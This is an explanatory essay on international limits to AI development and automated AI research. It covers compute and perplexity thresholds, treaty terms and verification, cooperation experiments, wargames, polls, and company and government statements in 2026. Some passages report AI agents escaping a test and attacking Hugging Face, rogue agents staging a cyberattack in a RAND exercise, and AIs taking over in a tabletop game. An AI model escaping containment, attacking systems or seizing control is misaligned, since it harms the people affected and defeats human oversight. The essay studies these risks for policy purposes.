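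The agreement would ban any training run that used more than 10^24 operations, the basic calculations a chip performs. Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers would need approval and would be monitored, and below 10^22 they could train freely. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would rule out new training runs as large as some that companies have already completed. People could still use existing models.

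To enforce these thresholds, the coalition would find existing AI chips, track new ones and inspect how their owners used them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored facility. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at half their top speed, would need about four years to perform 10^24 operations. At first, inspectors would have physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later reduce the need for visits.

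The agreement would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues give three reasons why limits on training are not enough:

- Better algorithms reduce the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 operations could produce a model as good as today's 10^24 models after about four years, without needing approval. At the tenfold rate that Cunningham and colleagues list as one estimate, this would take two years.
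- Progress can come suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the required operations about sevenfold on its own, with little warning.
- Researchers might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far less computing power.

Governments would check compliance with the research ban by interviewing researchers, protecting whistleblowers and gathering intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That argument becomes weaker as AI takes over the research, because fewer people would know about a violation and be able to report it.

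Scher and colleagues wanted to stop AI development before AI could automate its own research. They warn that once models can do much of this research, inspectors will have to monitor the use of finished models as well as the training of new ones, which will require much more invasive controls. By May 2026, Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's new code. A limit on automated research would therefore probably need those controls from the start, and the trade-off between transparency and security would be more severe than in the 2025 plan.

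The agreement is meant to include as many states as possible. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did nothing about other countries, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore use the measures against outsiders described earlier, from withholding chips to disrupting dangerous projects.

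Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up the American lead, might leak sensitive information and had no political support in 2025. They think leaders would accept these drawbacks if they understood the danger. Their plan shows how demanding a thorough limit would be, but a government less worried than they are could find reasons in it to refuse.

### The dispute over what to measure

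Limits on computing power are attractive because inspectors can count chips, but the number of operations in a training run is becoming a worse guide to how capable the model is. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (22 November 2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed using perplexity instead, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model with a perplexity of 4 is on average as unsure of the next piece of text as if it were choosing between four equally likely options, so a lower score is better.

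Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they would not cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, adopted the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed that developers should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each level, and that the levels could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Whether a company would benefit from cheating depends on these terms.

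Perplexity has a clear advantage over computing power as a measure because it usually falls when a company finds a better algorithm and trains a better model on the same chips, while the count of operations stays the same. Pachocki admits that publishing OpenAI's perplexity scores gives competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but he considers shared safety measures more important.

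The published perplexity scores suggest that a violator could now gain ground quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. If that pace is real and continues, one year of secret work could bring as much progress on this measure as seven years at the earlier pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the change might be a measurement artefact, though he doubts it. He also warns that differences in data and in how models split up text make it hard to compare companies' scores.

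A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Companies then use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and actions, to teach it to write code and solve problems. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining results. GPT-4o had an overall capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

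It is uncertain how much progress a perplexity limit would leave untouched. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast (range 35% to 75%) as the best open-weight models overall. If this also applied to the leading companies, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially since companies under such a limit would put more effort into other methods. Larsen and colleagues think existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training. They still support a perplexity limit, provided outside auditors check the results, because it would gain some time and create a standard that governments and companies could improve.

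On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own figures and a reply to OpenAI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he welcomes shared measures but argues that a limit on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable and be easy to game. He also argues that it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

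Kaplan also finds that most of the growth in AI capability in recent years has come from better algorithms rather than more computing power. This is a serious problem for treaties that limit the size of training runs. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), says that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. A ban on runs above that size would not have stopped any of those models. MIRI's limit is 100 times lower, but it too would become less effective each year unless the research ban worked.

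A treaty could still limit computing power by restricting the total a company uses to improve AI, instead of the size of its largest training run. Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Inspectors would have to distinguish research from ordinary work, which brings back the problem of the dead zone. But a rough distinction might be enough if the limit were low and the permitted share of research small.

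### How a limit would end

Anthropic argues that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined earlier arms and environmental treaties for guidance and found that none specified conditions for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Most only said how a state could leave.

Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. This would let governments sign before they agreed on what "safe" meant, but it would postpone one of the hardest disputes.

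A fixed end date can weaken the incentive to comply. Finke warns that developers who expect the limit to expire could use the time to prepare for a faster race. In the models of repeated play, states that know when cooperation will end also have less reason to cooperate beforehand. The possible extension helps a little because it makes the end date less certain.

Finke would also let a state leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that obtains enough chips to catch up and starts building a data centre. The fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far took about four months, so the members could resume their own work in time to stay ahead. If no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up, Finke would leave the clause out. The clause reassures a government that it won't be trapped in the agreement, but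 it also gives every member a legal way to restart the race.

### Terms that would make cheating less attractive

Changing the terms of the deal, like improving inspection, can help sustain a limit. In the example based on Coe and Vaynman's model, monitoring had to expose 94% of unsuccessful efforts when the prize was 200. Different terms can reduce that figure a lot.

Sharing benefits lowers the required detection rate by making the deal more valuable. If the deal's value to the state rises from 20 to 25, the rate falls from 94% to 73%. The other members must be able to withdraw these benefits from a violator. They can cut off access to a shared data centre or a supply of chips, but they can't take back a discovery. The 2025 draft would also preserve many ordinary benefits by allowing existing models and specialised systems such as self-driving cars, so states would give up less by joining.

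Agreed penalties can have a larger effect. If a violator caught before it succeeds also loses 20 through sanctions, the required detection rate falls to 47%. Finke doubts that such penalties could be used against great powers. He assumes that these states would face only minor material losses and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. A good reputation is worth less to a state that expects to become too powerful to need trading partners, so concern for reputation would deter a state least when it was most tempted to violate the agreement.

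Governments could also introduce a limit in stages, so that neither side risks much at once. If one stage kept the gain from cheating at 100 instead of 200, monitoring would need to expose only 39% of efforts to cheat. Scher and colleagues suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, then adding restrictions as trust and political support grow. This might avoid a dispute like the one in 1946 over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. But they warn that delay allows chips to spread and gives governments time to build secret facilities. A slow start could therefore make the final stages harder to check.

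Members could respond faster by agreeing on penalties before a violation occurs. Finke mentions a more drastic arrangement in which members would hold the keys to one another's AI infrastructure, and each could stop the others' work by withholding its key. In the breakout example, this could remove most of the six months needed to decide and respond, giving inspectors almost twice as long to detect a violation on the accelerating path. But each government would have to trust its rivals not to shut down its data centres for other reasons, and many would find that harder to accept than inspections.

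## Experiments, wargames and surveys

Game theory assumes that players work out their best choice and make it. Real people may misjudge a danger, trust a rival too little or turn down a deal that would benefit them. Researchers have tested this in laboratory experiments, where players win or lose real money, and in wargames, where they act as governments and companies in an invented crisis. They have also surveyed people's views on AI and the speed of its development.

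### A shared disaster in the laboratory

The closest laboratory parallel to a limit based on fear of losing control comes from climate change research. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put students into groups of ten that had to pool money to prevent a disaster.

Each student had €11 to spend and a separate fund of €20. Students could use the €11 to buy up to 20 chips each for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and each chip paid every member €0.05. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, every member lost €15 of their €20 fund. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged their own contributions, but the pledges were not binding.

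An equal share was 15 chips, which cost €6. If the other nine students bought their shares, a student who bought none saved €6 but lost €15.75, including the payments the missing chips would have brought. If the others bought none, one student could not reach 150 chips alone and did best to buy none too. This made the game a stag hunt, in which each player does best to cooperate only if the others do. Most groups avoided the disaster.

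Barrett and Dannenberg then introduced uncertainty about the danger. Players still cooperated when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, but cooperation collapsed when the threshold for avoiding it could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips.

The payoffs explain the difference. With an uncertain threshold, each chip after the hundredth lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. This was worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the ordinary payment, but an expensive chip cost €1. The same chip was worth €2 to the ten students together. The group therefore earned the most by buying all 200 chips, but each student earned more by leaving the expensive ones to others. There were only 100 cheap chips, and buying them all still left disaster almost certain, so even they were hardly worth buying. Uncertainty had turned the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. *Climate Treaties and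 Approaching Catastrophes* (Barrett, 2012) also derives this result for treaties between countries.

Later experiments support this finding. In *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015) found that every group succeeded when it knew the threshold, and that uncertainty generally made success less likely. Groups did especially badly when they didn't know the odds of different thresholds, and did better when some players made early, credible commitments.

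A little uncertainty about the threshold does much less harm. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted the level of uncertainty at which cooperation would start to fail, and their players behaved very differently on either side of it. With the payoffs used in 2012, that level is reached when the possible thresholds span about 16 chips. Accurate warnings can also help. In the experiment reported in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a signal that narrowed the threshold to within 10% of its true value improved cooperation, though not reliably, while a signal accurate to within 30% did not improve it.

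### From students to states

Nobody knows at what degree of automation people would lose control of AI research. Governments know less than the students did, because the students knew the range of possible thresholds and what would happen if they fell short. A treaty can set a red line without anyone knowing where the danger begins. Each government can argue that a little more automation would probably be safe, and that its own restraint would do little to prevent a disaster.

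This is a serious problem for the prediction that shared fear will make agreement easy. Better tests of AI systems could reduce the problem, but they would have to be very accurate, and developers still disagree about what to measure.

Vague knowledge of a danger may be better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* notes in its review of earlier work that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. The size of the loss also matters. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, a self-interested student would have bought the expensive chips if the loss had been at least €95, more than six times the actual €15. A government that expected human extinction might hold back despite similar uncertainty.

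States would also divide the burden differently from the students. Each student received only a tenth of the benefit from an extra chip, whereas China and the United States would each receive a large share of the benefit from preventing a disaster. Students could also make up for a member who bought too little, but if one country lost control of an AI system, extra caution by another might not help, so neither could safely leave restraint to its rival.

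These experiments test whether people will pay to avoid a shared disaster, but not whether they will give up a prize for being first. This is their biggest omission, and it makes cooperation more likely, because a student who refused to contribute saved at most €11 and could not use the money to dominate the others. The students also played for small sums and, unlike governments, did not command armies, answer to voters or negotiate for years with inspectors and sanctions available. Their choices are better evidence of how uncertainty changes cooperation than of how often states would cooperate.

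### Four years of Intelligence Rising

Wargames include the prize, and also the bargaining and threats that are missing from laboratory experiments. In the wargame Intelligence Rising, teams play the American and Chinese governments and AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) draws on the experience of people who ran 43 games over four years.

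In a game described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), companies usually ended up in a race. The game's developers found that companies emphasised safety to governments but often gave it a low priority in their own work. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The developers say this concern has grown over the years.

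Players made international agreements, and good outcomes almost always needed some coordination between rivals, but agreements were difficult to keep. Since the evidence comes from the facilitators' experience, it is more useful for finding common patterns than for estimating how often players would cooperate. The patterns fit the prisoner's dilemma better than the stag hunt. Players also responded to a rival's lead in ways that simple models leave out, such as attacking the rival.

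### RAND's exercises with American advisers

RAND has run a larger series of shorter exercises, called Infinite Potential. Girven, who works on the series, reports 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of play by policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. Each exercise lasts two hours, so an average run had about 13 players. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten later exercises on the use of AI to make biological weapons, which had 119 participants.

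The most relevant scenario is Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times. Participants first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for support. A facilitator acts as national security adviser, and the participants decide what to recommend to the president.

Predd and colleagues report that participants who worried more about falling behind China wanted to speed up American work or hinder Chinese work, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. All of them had read the same scenario, so their disagreement about which danger was greater came from their beliefs about the technology. It is harder to tell whether those beliefs caused their advice, because people who already favoured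 a tough policy may have adopted a view of AI that justified it.

Participants also wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether AGI would give a lasting advantage to whoever reached it first.

An accident might not bring rivals together. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes four runs of an exercise in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack. Participants favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. Advocates of a limit sometimes expect a warning shot, a serious but survivable accident, to persuade governments. In this exercise the accident could just as well have started a conflict, because participants first had to work out who was responsible.

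RAND's exercises are weak evidence about whether the United States and China would reach a deal. The participants advised the American president, and no second team with its own interests decided whether China would accept an offer.

### When only one government is afraid

Two tabletop exercises by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group, address that question more directly, though each is a single game. In one, a competent American government that was very worried about AI led an international agreement to pause development for as long as possible, and the humans easily kept control. In the other, China had the worried and competent government, while the other players acted as the participants expected their real counterparts to act, and the AIs took over.

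China failed because it had little to offer. The United States had more computing power and more international influence. One organiser thought China could have played more aggressively, but the scenario began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left little time.

China was also weak in the game where the Americans proposed the pause. It made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil were afraid to back it against the United States. China expected to lose the race without an agreement, so it was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future.

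These games suggest that an agreement depends more on the leader's fear than on the follower's. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, the leader is often happy to pause and the follower prefers to gamble. In the game with an American proposal, China thought its chance of winning was too small to justify the gamble. If it had expected to catch up, it might have demanded much better terms.

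### What the designers put in

In the first exercise, wanting a pause was part of the American government's assigned role, so the exercise could not show whether a real president would want one. It shows only that a pause could succeed in the designers' scenario once the leading state wanted it. Designers also choose how soon superintelligence arrives, how likely it is to be misaligned and how far ahead the leader is, and any of these choices can determine the result.

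The results may also depend on who takes part, since someone who spends an afternoon playing a game about superintelligence probably takes the idea more seriously than the average official. Some of RAND's funders, such as Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, also fund research on AI risk, although RAND says that donors have no influence on its findings.

Wargame designers could learn more by changing one assumption at a time. For example, they could give some groups a three-month lead and similar groups a two-year lead, then count how many of each sign an agreement and how many later break it. Until they do, wargames are most useful for revealing obstacles negotiators might overlook, such as a dispute over who caused an accident.

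### Researchers who know the technology

AI researchers advise governments and would have to work under a treaty's rules. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, researchers said that automation would make other dangers worse, and in 17 they worried that progress would outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Only six raised the danger that one company or country would pull too far ahead for anyone to catch up. The interviews therefore give more evidence of a shared fear of speed than of a belief that the winner would gain an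 unbeatable lead, though some researchers may have had such a lead in mind without mentioning it.

Concern about the danger did not lead researchers to agree on red lines. Some thought that a limit set too early would block useful work and one set too late would be useless. One researcher at a leading company called verification "a nightmare", and others thought enforcement would require unjustifiable surveillance. Almost all favoured transparency, such as compulsory reports on how far companies had automated their research. This would help governments judge their own positions without requiring any of them to stop, so a government could accept it while refusing a limit.

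Company researchers discussed the subject regularly at work, whereas many academics were sceptical of explosive growth. The company researchers see unreleased systems and have seen earlier doubts proved wrong. But their employers benefit when investors expect dramatic progress, and people who believe in such progress are more likely to join those companies.

Field and colleagues invited 182 people, of whom 25 (14%) took part. They found ten of the 25 through personal contacts and recommendations, some of them from a programme that trains AI safety researchers. People with strong views were probably more likely to accept. Even in a random sample, 20 out of 25 would be consistent with anything from about 61% to 91% of all researchers. The interviews also took place before the large advances of 2026.

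The interviews provide limited evidence about opinion in China. A professor from China told the interviewers that people there considered an intelligence explosion impossible or years away, and that Chinese companies mainly wanted to make money from applications. If Chinese leaders shared this view in 2025, they had little reason to fear losing control, but also little reason to expect a limit on automated research to hurt them much. A few researchers' impressions can't establish what those leaders believe, and the leaders' views may have changed since.

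### Public support for going slower

In a September 2026 poll, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Ortutay and Sanders report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) that the concern crosses party lines.

About eight in ten respondents said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. This suggests an American president could defend a limit at home more easily than the usual talk of a race implies. But respondents rated each goal separately, so they didn't have to choose between them.

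Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast may want the United States to slow down alone, only if China does too, or only under a treaty with inspections. The question about speed doesn't distinguish between these views. The other answers show that the difference could matter to many people. If 47% consider competition with China very important, then between 11% and 47% of adults hold that view and also think AI is moving too fast. These people might support a joint limit but oppose one that applied only to the United States.

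According to a summary by IFP, an American think tank, the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter asked their government to build the capacity to pace automated research through international coordination. They wanted the option of slowing down together with other countries, a smaller request than asking the United States to slow down first.

The public's worries also extend beyond automated research. Americans were about as likely to want the government to protect workers as to want it to keep AI under control. A Minnesota truck driver told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job. A limit on automated research would slow the arrival of better models, but companies could still replace workers with the models they already have. A politician could respond to much of this discontent with labour laws, without negotiating with China.

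## What companies and governments have said and done

In 2026 President Trump, President Xi and the heads of the leading AI companies all said publicly that AI needs some kind of control. These statements are weak evidence of what they would agree to, because someone who planned to race would have good reason to say the same things. A company or government provides stronger evidence when it gives up money, secrecy or speed, since few would do that for show.

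Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a government would accept a limit on automated AI research. If 90% of willing governments and 60% of unwilling ones would praise human control of AI in a speech, hearing the speech should raise the estimate to only 39%. If 50% of willing governments and 5% of unwilling ones would halt one of their own research programmes to show good faith, seeing a halt should raise the estimate from 30% to 81%. Sacrifices can also lower the estimate, because a government that spends money to protect its lead shows how much it values the lead.

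### Companies that want to slow down together

Many of the industry's senior scientists signed the July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Its signatories include Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They asked for international pacing tools, but the request did not oblige any company to slow down, so their employers gave up little.

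The statement may still have helped, because a public list of names is an easy way to show rivals in a stag hunt that others share their worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed it to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that a bad version could make things worse.

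Company heads became much more outspoken in September, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test over the summer and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

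- Outside evaluators work inside each leading company, with access like an employee's, to check that it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and would need government support.
- The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking the problem of verification seriously.

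Anthropic took the first step alone, giving up some secrecy but hardly any speed. The steps that would slow it down depend on its competitors and on governments. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would act this way whether it sincerely feared the technology or mainly wanted a reputation for caution.

In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Martin also thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma. He reports that leaders at OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed with Amodei within 24 hours, which was easy because nobody had to act first.

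Investors gave the companies a reason not to slow down. AI shares fell in the days after Amodei's essay, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars. Martin adds that capital spending on AI could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown would hurt the whole economy. This gives the American government a reason, unrelated to China, to resist a limit.

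Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, slowed the company's AI development and wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). He also said that OpenAI would delay its share sale until it could make confident decisions about safety. But by the end of September OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Delaying a public sale is much easier for a company that can raise that much privately. In the same week, OpenAI presented new products meant to make AI more persistent and independent.

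In November Amodei outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The law would set speed limits on self-improvement, pace the most capable models, and require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and adopted its 14-day wait before using a new model for further AI research.

The 14-day wait slows Anthropic a little. If a new model made research 20% faster than its predecessor, a company that waited 14 days to use it would lose about three days of work at the old pace. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei suggests for a law, it would lose 12 to 18 days. Even then, it would be far ahead of a company that gave up automated research.

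### The charge that Anthropic races while it warns

On 18 November a group of scientists, writers and company founders, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, accused Anthropic of a "reckless bid for technological dominance". Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) presents their case. The institute is an American nonprofit that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, and two of its founders signed the accusation, so it is a party to the dispute.

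Much of its evidence comes from Anthropic. In the prospectus for its share sale, the company disclosed that Claude writes more than 90% of its own code. It also wrote that it might "imminently" reach the point, defined in its safety policy, where AI dramatically accelerates its progress. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, says that the company has described recursive self-improvement to investors as a competitive advantage. The prospectus deserves more weight than an essay or a speech, because investors can sue the company if it misleads them.

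The Future of Life Institute also cites a METR report, which found that automation had made AI development at Anthropic nearly twice as fast. If that is right, a company that gave up automation while its rivals kept working at the faster pace would fall about six months behind them in a year.

Earlier in 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to pause development that it considered unsafe. Those promises would have bound Anthropic even if its rivals continued, whereas it now asks for rules that would bind everyone. The change shows that fear of a race was not enough to make even one of the most worried companies keep a promise to stop alone. Amodei's warnings may still be sincere, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma can fear a race and still join it.

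A fairer test of Anthropic's sincerity is whether it supports rules that also bind its competitors. The Future of Life Institute says Anthropic does so only when the rules are weak. According to the institute, the company refused to back a Californian safety bill until legislators had removed key provisions, and experts criticised Anthropic's leaked draft of a federal law for weakening state efforts. Amodei would presumably answer that the speed limits in the November outline would restrict Anthropic too. Nobody can say how hard the company would push for such a law until a legislature considers one.

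Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because, in his view, authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining its controls on chip exports. China would then have to accept both a limit on its research and a handicap that the United States didn't share. This is a much worse offer than the knowledge-sharing bargain in Stafford and Trager's model, where the trailing state receives something for staying behind.

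### An American government that expects to win

The Trump administration has asked AI companies to be more open without requiring them to slow down. Earlier in 2026, Trump postponed an executive order on AI because it might hinder competition with China, according to Senator Banks's office (2026). Less than two weeks later, he signed an order asking companies to voluntarily share advanced models with the government before releasing them.

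In August the companies agreed to a voluntary framework for these reviews, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public could not see it. A secret framework may be useful to American officials, but it can't reassure China, which has no way to know what the companies agreed to or whether they have kept to it.

Trump gave his reasons for rejecting a slowdown most clearly in September. "Whoever wins with AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland. On 24 September, as Xi visited the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took to mean that he still opposed new restrictions. Two days later he said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He also said he would rather not combine its AI efforts with China's, because "when you're leading, you don't open it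 up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

Trump's remark makes the first-mover argument, but he was talking about cooperation in general, and a limit on research need not require either country to share its technology. He also compared the fear that AI could kill everyone to "hoaxes" such as global warming. He therefore had two reasons to refuse a limit, since he thought that the United States was winning and that the danger was not real. Either reason would have been enough, so his refusal doesn't show which mattered more.

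Trump may also have overestimated the American lead. In January he had said that the United States led China "by a lot". Tuquero (2026), in *Trump says the U.S. leads China 'by a lot' in AI*, found that experts put the lead at a few months, although the American advantage in chips was much larger. A president who believes in a long, secure lead will overestimate what the United States would give up by accepting a limit. He will also worry less that China might secretly overtake the United States, which a verified limit would prevent.

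On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump called "morally binding". It recommends four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and mentions possible future laws or regulations. Basu summarises its terms as pressing ahead, sounding optimistic and leaving companies to police themselves.

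Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Both could support it because it did not settle the hardest question. Still, outside evaluators could later help enforce a limit, since they would already know how each company does its research.

### One hotline in two official records

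The September summit also produced a small agreement between the two governments. They promised a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow.

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 but kept building nuclear weapons for decades. A hotline makes a race less likely to end in an accidental war, so governments can want one whether or not they want to stop racing. A call to Beijing might have helped participants in RAND's exercise on rogue AI agents find out who was responsible, but it would not have shown them how much of China's AI research was automated.

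Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to raise through the channel, or what the U.S. and China would have to tell each other. Either government could therefore lose control of a model and say nothing without breaking the agreement.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' descriptions of the deal, which differ in wording. The White House said the two countries had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and had set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The Americans expected the next exchange "by November" and the Chinese "in November".

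Otherwise, the texts match closely, and neither contains a limit. The difference in names is harmless here, but it would be a problem in a treaty, because each government could announce a limit on "self-improvement" and later discover that the other had meant something else. In 1952, Nitze raised the same difficulty about an arms standstill.

Trump said afterwards that he and Xi "didn't spend that much time" on AI. Critics in Washington and abroad thought the leaders had missed an opportunity. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete globally. She thought this made it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together.

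### What China has asked for

Xi has sounded more willing to control AI than Trump. At the September summit he said the two countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control". He also urged the United States to coordinate on safety when they met again in November.

Xi's words may not support the prediction that the state that is behind will ask for limits, because "human control" could mean many things. In 2024 the Beijing scientists asked that no AI system improve itself without human approval and assistance, but Xi did not ask for this. A company whose managers could switch off an automated research system might say that the system was already under human control.

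China objects to American controls on exports of chips and other equipment, which it says constrain its companies. Lifting the controls would help China catch up. NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) reports that Xi also called for a greater global effort on AI in July, at a conference where the Chinese company Huawei planned to show a powerful AI computing system.

On 16 July, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, headquartered in China. The organization gives China a forum to influence AI rules and win support from developing countries. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) treats it as part of a competition for influence, and describes a September statement by the G20's innovation ministers as the start of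 an American response.

The ministers of the G20, a group of large economies that includes China and the United States, agreed in that statement on policies that favour innovation and on training for workers. So rival governments can sign the same text on AI fairly quickly if it helps them develop the technology, but this doesn't show they would agree to limit it.

In mid-November, an article in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and threaten human survival. The China analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese publication (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*).

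The party journal's warning is important evidence against the idea that only Westerners fear losing control of AI, and it contrasts with the scepticism that a professor from China described to Field and colleagues in 2025. A party journal would be unlikely to print such a warning if the subject were still unacceptable to discuss. But as jacquesthibs points out, some readers may take the article as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The article also doesn't call for slowing down.

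Foreign readers should also be cautious because China is behind in AI and would gain if the warning persuaded Americans to slow down while Chinese companies continued. The United States would be giving up more if one of its state journals printed the same warning, because it has the lead. A Chinese warning aimed mainly at party officials is still more credible than one written for a foreign audience, since the party has less reason to mislead its own members.

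### China's own self-improvement projects

Chinese companies are trying to automate AI research too. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI. Zhipu, one of China's leading developers, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

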